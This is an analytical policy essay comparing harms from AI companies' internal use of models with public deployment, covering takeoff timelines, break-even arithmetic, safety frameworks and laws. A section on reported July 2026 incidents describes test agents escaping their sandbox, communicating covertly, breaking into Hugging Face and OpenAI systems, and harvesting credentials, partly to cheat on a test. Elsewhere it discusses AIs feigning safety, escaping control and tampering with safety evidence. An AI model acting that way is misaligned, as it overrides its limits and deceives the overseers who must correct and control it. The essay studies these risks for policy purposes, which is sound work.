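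Sam Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that many at OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff "the safest quadrant" of the four. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* explains the reasoning without fully endorsing it. It grants that a late and slow takeoff would be safer still if companies could choose it, but argues that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely, because more companies will join the race and more chips will be available to the first system that can use them. It also argues that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it, since researchers can then study the powerful systems themselves. One reader objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology.

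If takeoff came late but was fast, outsiders would have decades to prepare but little time to react once it began. *Are short AI timelines really higher-leverage?* argues that the extra time would probably help. Models like today's could spread through the economy and improve how governments make decisions. They could also help more people develop biological weapons, though they might strengthen defences against them too. Internal models could be even further ahead of public ones than in an early takeoff, because after 20 more years of chip production a company could run far more automated researchers from the start. Internal use would still carry more risk than public use, but a government that had spent the 2030s securing its power grid would face less risk from any model.

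Most sceptics expect the late and slow case, in which internal models stay a few months ahead of public ones and society adapts to each generation as it comes out. Most harm then comes from the use of AI in hospitals, schools and offices, or by criminals.

### How firm the table is

The table assumes that companies wait four months, but the delay could change the lead as much as the speed of takeoff does. If progress were only twice as fast as usual but a company withheld its models for two years, its lead would be 48 months, more than the about 40 months in the early and fast case. Internal use might then rank higher even in a slow takeoff. But since rivals usually catch up within months, most of the industry would have to withhold its models for two years.

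Researchers disagree about whether companies would keep models that can do AI research to themselves. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected companies to release them. Twelve of the 25 mentioned the advantage over competitors as a reason for secrecy, and ten mentioned the shortage of computing power. Ten said that the need for revenue and investment pushes companies to release. The team invited 182 people and interviewed 25, so the sample is small and not random.

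The four cases are not equally likely, because the date of automation is evidence about the speed of takeoff. Cotra notes that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect later automation, which would leave more time for progress to speed up beforehand. Tom Davidson's older model, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, links the two through the computing power needed to train human-level AI. In that model, if the requirement were 100,000 times lower than his central estimate, human-level AI would arrive sooner and takeoff would be much faster, with about a 40% chance of taking less than a year. However, earlier automation could also slow takeoff, because fewer chips would be available.

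The early-and-fast and late-and-slow cases seem more likely than the mixed ones. News that automation is close should therefore make people somewhat more worried about internal use relative to public use, and make them treat the problem as more urgent.

### What the date decides

Suppose a government needs three years to pass a law on internal use and train inspectors to enforce it. If it starts in December 2026, it will be ready at the end of 2029. That is probably a year too late if Clark's forecast is right. If Kwa's forecast of 99% automation in 2032 is right, the government will be ready more than two years early. If the AI academics' median of 2047 is right, it could spend a decade studying the matter before starting and still be ready in time.

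The expected date of automation also affects which preparations are worth making. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, another version of the note on longer timelines, says that detailed plans based on existing safety techniques are most valuable if automation is near, while building up AI safety research in China or supporting politicians early in their careers pays off more if it is far away. But the date doesn't determine whether internal use is more dangerous than public use. A government that expects a fast takeoff in 2045 should put internal use first but has more time to prepare, whereas one that expects a slow takeoff in 2028 should act quickly, mostly to protect people from publicly available models.

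### Harm that starts inside a company and happens outside

Anyone ranking internal and public use by risk has to decide how to count a disaster that begins during internal use but happens after release. *Beware delaying public deployment* describes an AI takeover in which a released model does the direct harm. The post still treats internal use as the decisive step, because an earlier internal model has already shaped the released model's goals. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 builds a misaligned successor in late 2027, and company and government leaders are deferring to it by December. In the ending where this leads to disaster, AI does not kill humanity until 2030.

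This way of counting is right only if a check before release would fail. The post gives several reasons to think it would. A sufficiently capable AI could pretend to be safe or outmanoeuvre the people trying to control it, and its developers might release it anyway because they feared a rival. It could also escape, or a thief could copy it. These reasons are strong if a fast takeoff produces a model far more capable than its examiners. They are weaker in a slow takeoff, where the model would be only slightly more capable than ones people already understood.

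A sensible rule is to attribute a harm to the stage at which people had their last good chance to prevent it. A harm counts toward internal use if only a limit on internal use would have prevented it, and toward public use if a competent test before release would have caught the problem. Under this rule, a fast takeoff shifts some harms from public use to internal use without making them any worse.

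Ordinary misuse comes mostly from public use, and the post accepts that delaying a release probably reduces it in the short run. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because defenders also lack access to the model and a large jump in ability when it comes out may catch society unprepared. In the long run, according to the post, delay is probably harmful.

### A break-even example

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not estimates. Let the harm from public use be 1, however fast AI progresses. Let the harm from internal use be 0.2 if takeoff is slow and 20 if it is fast. If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, the expected harm from internal use is

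0.2 × (1 − p) + 20 × p = 0.2 + 19.8p

This is more than 1 if p is above 0.8/19.8, or about 4%. So someone who is 95% sure that takeoff will be slow should still rank internal use as the greater danger.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 20. If internal use does only 3 times as much harm as public use in a fast takeoff, the break-even probability rises to 0.8/2.8, or about 29%. Public use may also become more harmful in a fast takeoff, since criminals would get stronger models before anyone had prepared for them. If I is the harm from internal use in a fast takeoff and P is the harm from public use, then

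break-even p = 0.8/(0.8 + I − P)

The 0.8 is how much worse public use is when takeoff is slow.

| Internal harm if fast (I) | Public harm if fast (P) | Internal use ranks higher if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 4% |
| 3 | 1 | 29% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% |
| 3 | 5 | Never |

In the last row, public use is worse whether takeoff is fast or slow, so internal use can't rank first at any probability of fast takeoff. The formula doesn't apply to that row because I is smaller than P.

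A figure like 20 makes sense if a misaligned AI could permanently fix the goals of every later system, or if a few people could use a secret model to take over a country, and a figure like 3 if a fast takeoff would be milder. Chan and colleagues list some reasons why it might be. AI could become superhuman in a few fields, such as hacking and mathematics, long before it became superhuman in general. Automated researchers could also work on safety. In computer security, defences might improve as quickly as attacks, though in biology they probably would not, because a virus spreads by itself while a vaccine has to be delivered to each person.

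Published forecasts of takeoff fall on both sides of these thresholds. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden gave about a 20% chance that full automation would lead to more than ten years' progress in under a year. Their model gives roughly the same chance of a takeoff faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*. At 20%, internal use ranks higher if its harm in a fast takeoff is 20, and public use ranks higher if that harm is 3. Two people who accept the same probability can therefore rank the two uses differently if they disagree about how much harm internal use would do in a fast takeoff.

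Davidson and Houlden also gave about a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in under a year. That probability is higher than both 4% and 29%, but it belongs with a lower estimate of harm, because a threefold pace would leave outsiders much more time than a tenfold one.

These are also the chances of a fast takeoff *if* AI fully automates research. To get the chance over a fixed period, one must multiply them by the chance that full automation happens in that period. Greenblatt gave full automation about a 26% chance by the end of 2028, so the chance of a very fast takeoff beginning by then is about 5%, just above the lowest threshold. With Clark's 60%, it is 12%. A sceptic who gives automation only a 10% chance by then gets 2%, and should put public use first for the next two years even with a harm of 20. Timelines can therefore change the ranking for someone planning only a short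 way ahead, but they matter much less to someone comparing all the harm the two uses will ever do.

### Small chances of extreme harm

In the first row of the table, with p at 5%, the expected harm from internal use is 1.19, of which 1.0 comes from the fast takeoff. Doubling the harm of a fast takeoff would add as much to the total as doubling its probability, so estimating the harm carefully is as important as estimating the probability carefully.

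Critics object that this kind of reasoning can justify almost anything. If the harm is 10,000 instead of 20, a probability of less than one in ten thousand is enough to put internal use first. Nobody can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented event is one in ten thousand or one in ten million, so the conclusion depends on how large a harm someone imagines. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over a wallet and can make up for any doubt by promising more.

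Opponents of strict limits on AI companies can also point to frightening possibilities. Such limits might let a dictatorship win the race, or delay a cure for cancer by ten years. If tiny chances count, each side can find one that supports its position.

The objection is convincing against probabilities like one in ten thousand, but much less so against 5% or 20%. People buy insurance and evacuate towns over chances of that size. Ignoring every chance below 1% would not change any of the break-even figures in the table. A better objection is that the 20% comes from a model with uncertain inputs and the harm of 20 has no source. This is a reason to distrust the ranking when internal and public use are close, and to favour precautions that do not depend on it. IFP takes this approach when it recommends measures that have benefits even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely.

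### The July 2026 incidents at OpenAI

Internal use of AI models has already caused harm, so some of its danger does not depend on a forecast. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack when they escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face and part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal research model the company had never intended to release was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, from its commercial line, was also involved.

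About 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had found a way to communicate. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator access to a research computing cluster and could read 956 stored secrets, including login credentials. OpenAI traces much of this to attempts to cheat on the test, but some agents set their tasks aside to collect information and login details that might help the group. OpenAI says customer data and products were unaffected.

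Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had described a separate incident the day before it admitted its role in the breach. In that incident, a pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

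These incidents are strong evidence that internal use is already risky. The main model had no customers, so a rule that applied only to public release would not have covered it. Axios reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, concluded that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". The models were also more dangerous inside the company than they would have been as products, because OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. When it later repeated the hacking test with ChatGPT's standing instructions and software, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

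OpenAI also missed chances to stop the agents. A team had seen some of the unauthorised communication in late May, and a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but staff let the test continue. OpenAI had good intentions and good tools, but it had not used the tools on its own tests. It calculates that the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

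But the incidents don't show that internal use is the riskiest use. Total risk depends on how dangerous each use is and how much people use the model. If a model is 100 times as likely to cause an accident in an internal test, but customers use it 1,000 times as much, customers will have ten times as many accidents. Customers can also cause harm deliberately. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon, and criminals would then have a tool that attacks strangers on request. The harm at Hugging Face was limited, and flattering chatbots may well have hurt more people.

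The agents were also taking a hacking test, not doing AI research. OpenAI would have needed such a test even if it had banned AI from writing its code, because the results help it decide which safeguards customers' models need. Part of the risk therefore came from preparing for public release. The break-in supports METR's 2025 warning that a model can do harm before release, but it provides little evidence about whether models will speed up research or corrupt their successors.

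The agents obtained administrator access to computers that OpenAI used for research. They seem to have done this mainly to cheat on a test, but a model that wanted to influence its successor would need much the same access. The incident therefore makes one step in the story of Agent-4 more believable. It doesn't show whether a model would have such an aim, or whether research would be moving too fast for anyone to notice.

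### What a sceptic should still accept

Even someone who expects no takeoff has to worry about the three harms that METR described: theft of the weights, misuse by insiders, and actions that no one intended. Slow progress makes these harms less extreme but doesn't prevent them. Thieves want the best model available, however far ahead of public models it is. Today's models are already capable enough for an employee to misuse one that refuses nothing. The agents got into Hugging Face even though the company had many AI experts.

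Oversight could also weaken without any takeoff, because it depends partly on how much work people hand over. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, in which AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. If the share keeps rising, within a few years some of the staff who check the results may never have done that kind of work themselves.

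A sceptic can accept all this and still rank public use first, as in the slow half of the break-even example, where internal use does a fifth as much harm. That is a lot of harm for something that happens inside a handful of companies. Internal use could be the better target for prevention, per user or per dollar spent, because it would require better monitoring at a few companies rather than watching how millions of customers use AI.

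## Rules for internal use while the forecasts disagree

Any rule about internal use relies on a forecast. A law that requires tests only before public release is adequate only if little can go wrong earlier. A company that reports on its internal models every six months assumes that not much will change between reports. If AI progressed at ten times its ordinary pace, the most recent report would describe models that the company had long since replaced.

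AI companies have mostly handled the disagreement by setting thresholds. They promise certain precautions now and more once AI reaches a stated level of research ability. Choosing that level still involves an implicit forecast, because a threshold is useful only if there is time to act after AI reaches it.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, describes two ways of crossing the threshold for automated AI research. One is to have models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has two conditions:

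1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help.
2. Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or chips, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold, and at double the rate it would grow 81-fold.

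Anthropic has reworded this test twice in 2026. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that the test meant a doubling of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity, which would be much easier to double. In July it decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic wants the test to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress would not indicate. But if ideas became harder to find, progress could stay steady even as staff handed nearly all their work to AI. Staff would then understand much less of the research, and the test would not detect that change.

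On 1 September, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low and described its newest model's contribution as in line with current trends. On 6 November, Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amended share prospectus, that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

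Anthropic does not think that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is close to replacing its researchers. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### What crossing the threshold changes

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop using its models for research, or to slow down. The company plans to do the following:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers;
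- log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or by models;
- examine its models systematically for misaligned behaviour;
- become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- publish its findings, with outside review.

The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry. For example, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even its chief executive could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, and it should allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. Earlier versions of the policy promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused while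 careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of AI development.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, but Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither situation is a close race between companies that don't trust each other, which is what people who expect a fast takeoff fear most. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the original prospectus that Anthropic will not slow its research unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate research.

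GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* takes a mixed view of the February change. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company would break under pressure, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The promises were not quite as firm as they looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said it might if other developers made no similar commitments.

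The policy covers internal use. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and each report must include any internal model whose risks significantly exceed those already reported. At a minimum, this means any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If it finds such a model between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that, for several kinds of misalignment, catastrophic harm is more likely to come from Anthropic's own use of its models than from customers' use.

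METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR agreed with the August report that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July.

### Why a doubling may come too late

Kwa objected that a company's research could become far more than twice as fast before the acceleration test detected anything. He was responding to Anthropic's April wording, which referred to a doubling attributable to AI. The company keeps buying chips while AI's contribution grows towards a doubling. If it has eight times as much compute by then, Greenblatt's formula implies that the extra compute speeds up research by a further factor of about 2.55. On Kwa's figures, research would therefore already be 5.1 times as fast when the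 test detected the doubling.

The July wording still has this problem. AI no longer has to account for the whole doubling, but Anthropic still compares the pace of progress with the pace it would expect without AI, and having more chips raises that expected pace. By METR's October estimates, Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before, but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. This may be one reason Anthropic relied on what it expected from future models.

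The figure of 5.1 probably overstates how much faster the models themselves would improve. AI companies' compute grew rapidly for years before AI helped much with research, and much of that growth was needed just to keep progress steady as ideas became harder to find. But the objection holds in a weaker form, because a bank that must repair its software before the next model can break into it has the same amount of time whether chips or automated researchers produced that model.

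Evidence of acceleration also arrives late, because a benchmark score reflects research that the company did months earlier. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has recognised a significant acceleration only after it happened. If it did cross the threshold by mid-July, it took almost four months to say so, and in that time it made progress that would ordinarily have taken nearly eight months. However, Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, lean towards thinking that it had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

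Allowing Anthropic to act on its forecasts reduces the delay, but forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic removed its forecasts for future models, along with other material, from METR's published assessment.

The best measure depends on the danger. The total pace of progress, whatever the cause, is the best measure of how much time outsiders have to prepare. The part of the speedup that comes from AI is the best measure for runaway self-improvement. The share of research that AI completes without close supervision is the best measure for the loss of human oversight, and it can rise even if the pace of progress does not. A company could set a separate threshold for each measure.

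### Other companies and the law

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI that improves AI. A model reaches "High" if it helps each of OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024, and OpenAI must then strengthen its security. A model reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months running it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework also covers important agents that only OpenAI's staff use.

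The promise to halt is firmer than anything Anthropic's threshold triggers, but it applies only at a fivefold speedup, while Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. By Greenblatt's formula, with compute unchanged, a fivefold speedup requires a researcher uplift of about 19, compared with 3.5 for a doubling. If takeoff is fast, there may be little time between a fivefold speedup and AI that its developers can't control.

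The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework separates acceleration from automation. AI reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost. At either level, the framework calls for stronger security, and for a review of the safety case before large-scale internal use and before release. It gives no number for "substantially", which leaves more room for judgement than Anthropic's threshold of a doubling.

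The laws in California and New York mostly require companies to explain their own rules. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send the state a summary of these assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Developers set their own thresholds, so a company that expects slow progress can base its rules on that forecast and still obey the law. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended to resemble SB 53, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

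In Europe, the main guide is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. But Toner and colleagues point out that the Act may not cover internal use outside the EU, and the leading American developers do much of their research in the United States. They also found that neither the Code nor SB 53 reveals much about how far companies have automated their research.

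### Acting now or waiting for a trigger

A government that trusts a forecast of early and fast automation could limit automated research now, for instance by capping how much compute AI agents may use for it. Or it could pass an "if-then" rule that takes effect only when a company reaches a measured level of automation or speed.

If a country limits internal use immediately and the forecast behind the limit is wrong, it loses some of the benefits of faster progress, such as new medicines, and gains little safety. Foreign companies may overtake its own, and people may take later warnings less seriously. If the forecast is right, the limit gives the country more time when it most needs it.

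An if-then rule still relies on a forecast, even though it seems to suit everyone because it imposes little burden if automation never comes. It works only if there is time to respond after the trigger. Suppose evaluators need three months to confirm that a company has crossed the threshold, and the company needs another three to put safeguards in place. If progress stays at twice its ordinary pace, the company will make 12 months' worth of ordinary progress before the safeguards are in place. If the pace jumps to ten times the ordinary one as soon as the company crosses the threshold, it will make 60 months' worth.

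A lower threshold would give more time but produce more false alarms. Even METR's detailed assessment of Anthropic left a range of about 1.3 to 3, so evaluators can't say with confidence whether a company has crossed a threshold of 2. An easier improvement is to prepare the response in advance. In the example, having safeguards ready on the day of confirmation would halve the delay.

IFP recommends an if-then rule as its version of "pacing", which the AI companies' employees had asked for without defining. The government would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company exceeded that level, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing applications, making automated research safer or helping society withstand its effects. AI could still improve much faster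 than it does today, but IFP wants to avoid weekly or daily jumps in ability like that of the first Claude Mythos model.

IFP also thinks such thresholds could help opposing camps compromise. A sceptic who is sure that AI research will never accelerate much can accept strict rules that apply only if it does, because they expect the rules never to take effect. The sceptic still risks a false alarm, for instance if a company doubles its pace mainly by buying chips. Requiring proof that AI caused the speedup would prevent this, but gathering that proof would delay the response even further.

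For the present, IFP proposes 23 measures and five criteria for choosing them. The measures should:

1. target only AI development that could do serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely;
4. not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. not create a regulator that others could easily misuse.

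Stronger cybersecurity easily meets the third criterion, because it also protects hospitals from ordinary criminals. So does a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, which would have plenty to do even if progress were slow. IFP also wants the government to develop ways to verify what AI data centres are doing. These methods would mainly be useful if countries someday agreed to limit automated research, but they could take years to develop.

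| Approach | If takeoff is slow or never comes | If takeoff is early and fast |
|---|---|---|
| Limit automated research now | Lost benefits and lost ground to rivals | Buys time before the danger |
| Act when a company crosses a threshold | Little cost, apart from false alarms | May act too late |
| Adopt measures that are useful anyway | Modest cost and some benefit | Softens the harm but doesn't slow research |

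The third criterion rules out the strongest measures. A cap on automated research has no value if automated research is harmless, so a government that adopted only measures with guaranteed benefits would never slow that research down. Someone who assumes extreme harm, and therefore accepts low break-even probabilities, will find this too weak. IFP proposes adopting measures now that are useful either way, and setting a conditional rule for later. This is reasonable if the trigger comes early enough, but risky if takeoff could accelerate from twice to ten times the ordinary pace within a few months.

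### Evidence that both camps can explain away

New evidence may not settle the disagreement between forecasts. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together researchers, forecasters, officials and company staff to ask what evidence would settle it. Toner and colleagues report that participants with strong views fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress to extremely capable AI and the other expecting slower progress that levels off. Each group can use its assumptions to explain why contrary evidence is only temporary.

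At the time, for example, models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the models would soon catch up. As AI takes over more research tasks, people expecting fast progress see progress gaining speed. Sceptics reply that AI has taken over the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so it will only reach the hard ones sooner.

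METR's assessment of Anthropic is a similar case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Toner and colleagues had written ten months earlier that the absence of a visible bottleneck may mean either that none exists or that existing ones don't matter yet.

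The workshop still thought evidence was worth collecting and proposed 14 indicators. The table groups some of them, and its last column covers whether each would distinguish between the two camps' forecasts. The workshop ranked the indicators on different criteria, value and feasibility.

| Indicator | Would it separate the camps? |
|---|---|
| Length of task AI can complete | No. Both expect it to grow |
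| Benchmarks for engineering and for running experiments | No. Sceptics already accept that AI does this work well |
| "Messy" tasks with vague goals; learning new skills on the job | Yes, if AI succeeds. Failure proves less |
| Benchmarks for research ideas and for research strategy | Yes, but perhaps too late |
| How companies divide research spending | Partly. Compute for experiments that AI designs shows trust in its taste |
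| Whom companies hire and lay off | Hardly. Staff may lose their role before hiring changes |
| Size and difficulty of the tasks staff delegate to AI | Only if people also stop checking the results |
| Whether people keep finding new kinds of research work | Yes |
| Gap between internal and public models | No. It shows how much companies withhold, as well as how fast they progress |
| Pace of improvement in training methods | Yes, if it allows for growth in compute |
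| Researchers' impressions | No. People misjudge how much AI helps them |

An indicator can be useful even if it doesn't help show which forecast is right. The gap between internal and public models is little evidence of whether takeoff will be fast, but a government needs to know how large that gap is under any forecast.

The most informative indicators are those on which the camps make opposite predictions. One is what happens after AI takes over coding and experiments. The sceptics are probably right if progress then turns out to depend on some new task that only people can do, and probably wrong if AI takes over each new task within a few months. Another is how quickly training methods improve, measured by the compute needed to reach a fixed result. Believers in a fast takeoff would find it hard to explain a steady rate over several years of increasing automation, while sceptics would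 find it hard to explain a rate that kept rising without a matching rise in compute.

Benchmarks for ideas and strategy would test the sceptics' main claim directly, but Toner and colleagues knew of none in early 2026. They warn that AI may make little visible progress on this kind of work until shortly before it can do everything. They suggest tracking how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments and then to proposing them, since that may help predict when it will reach the last stage.

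Most of this information exists only inside the companies, which release it selectively. Governments could require them to disclose it, but some workshop participants with government experience were wary of strict requirements. Companies already told officials a good deal informally, and a legal duty might lead them to have lawyers approve every statement. A fixed list of indicators could also become outdated. Toner and colleagues describe one option in which companies would give the government detailed figures in private and publish a more general report. Officials could then check whether a company had reached a threshold without revealing to its rivals how it got there.
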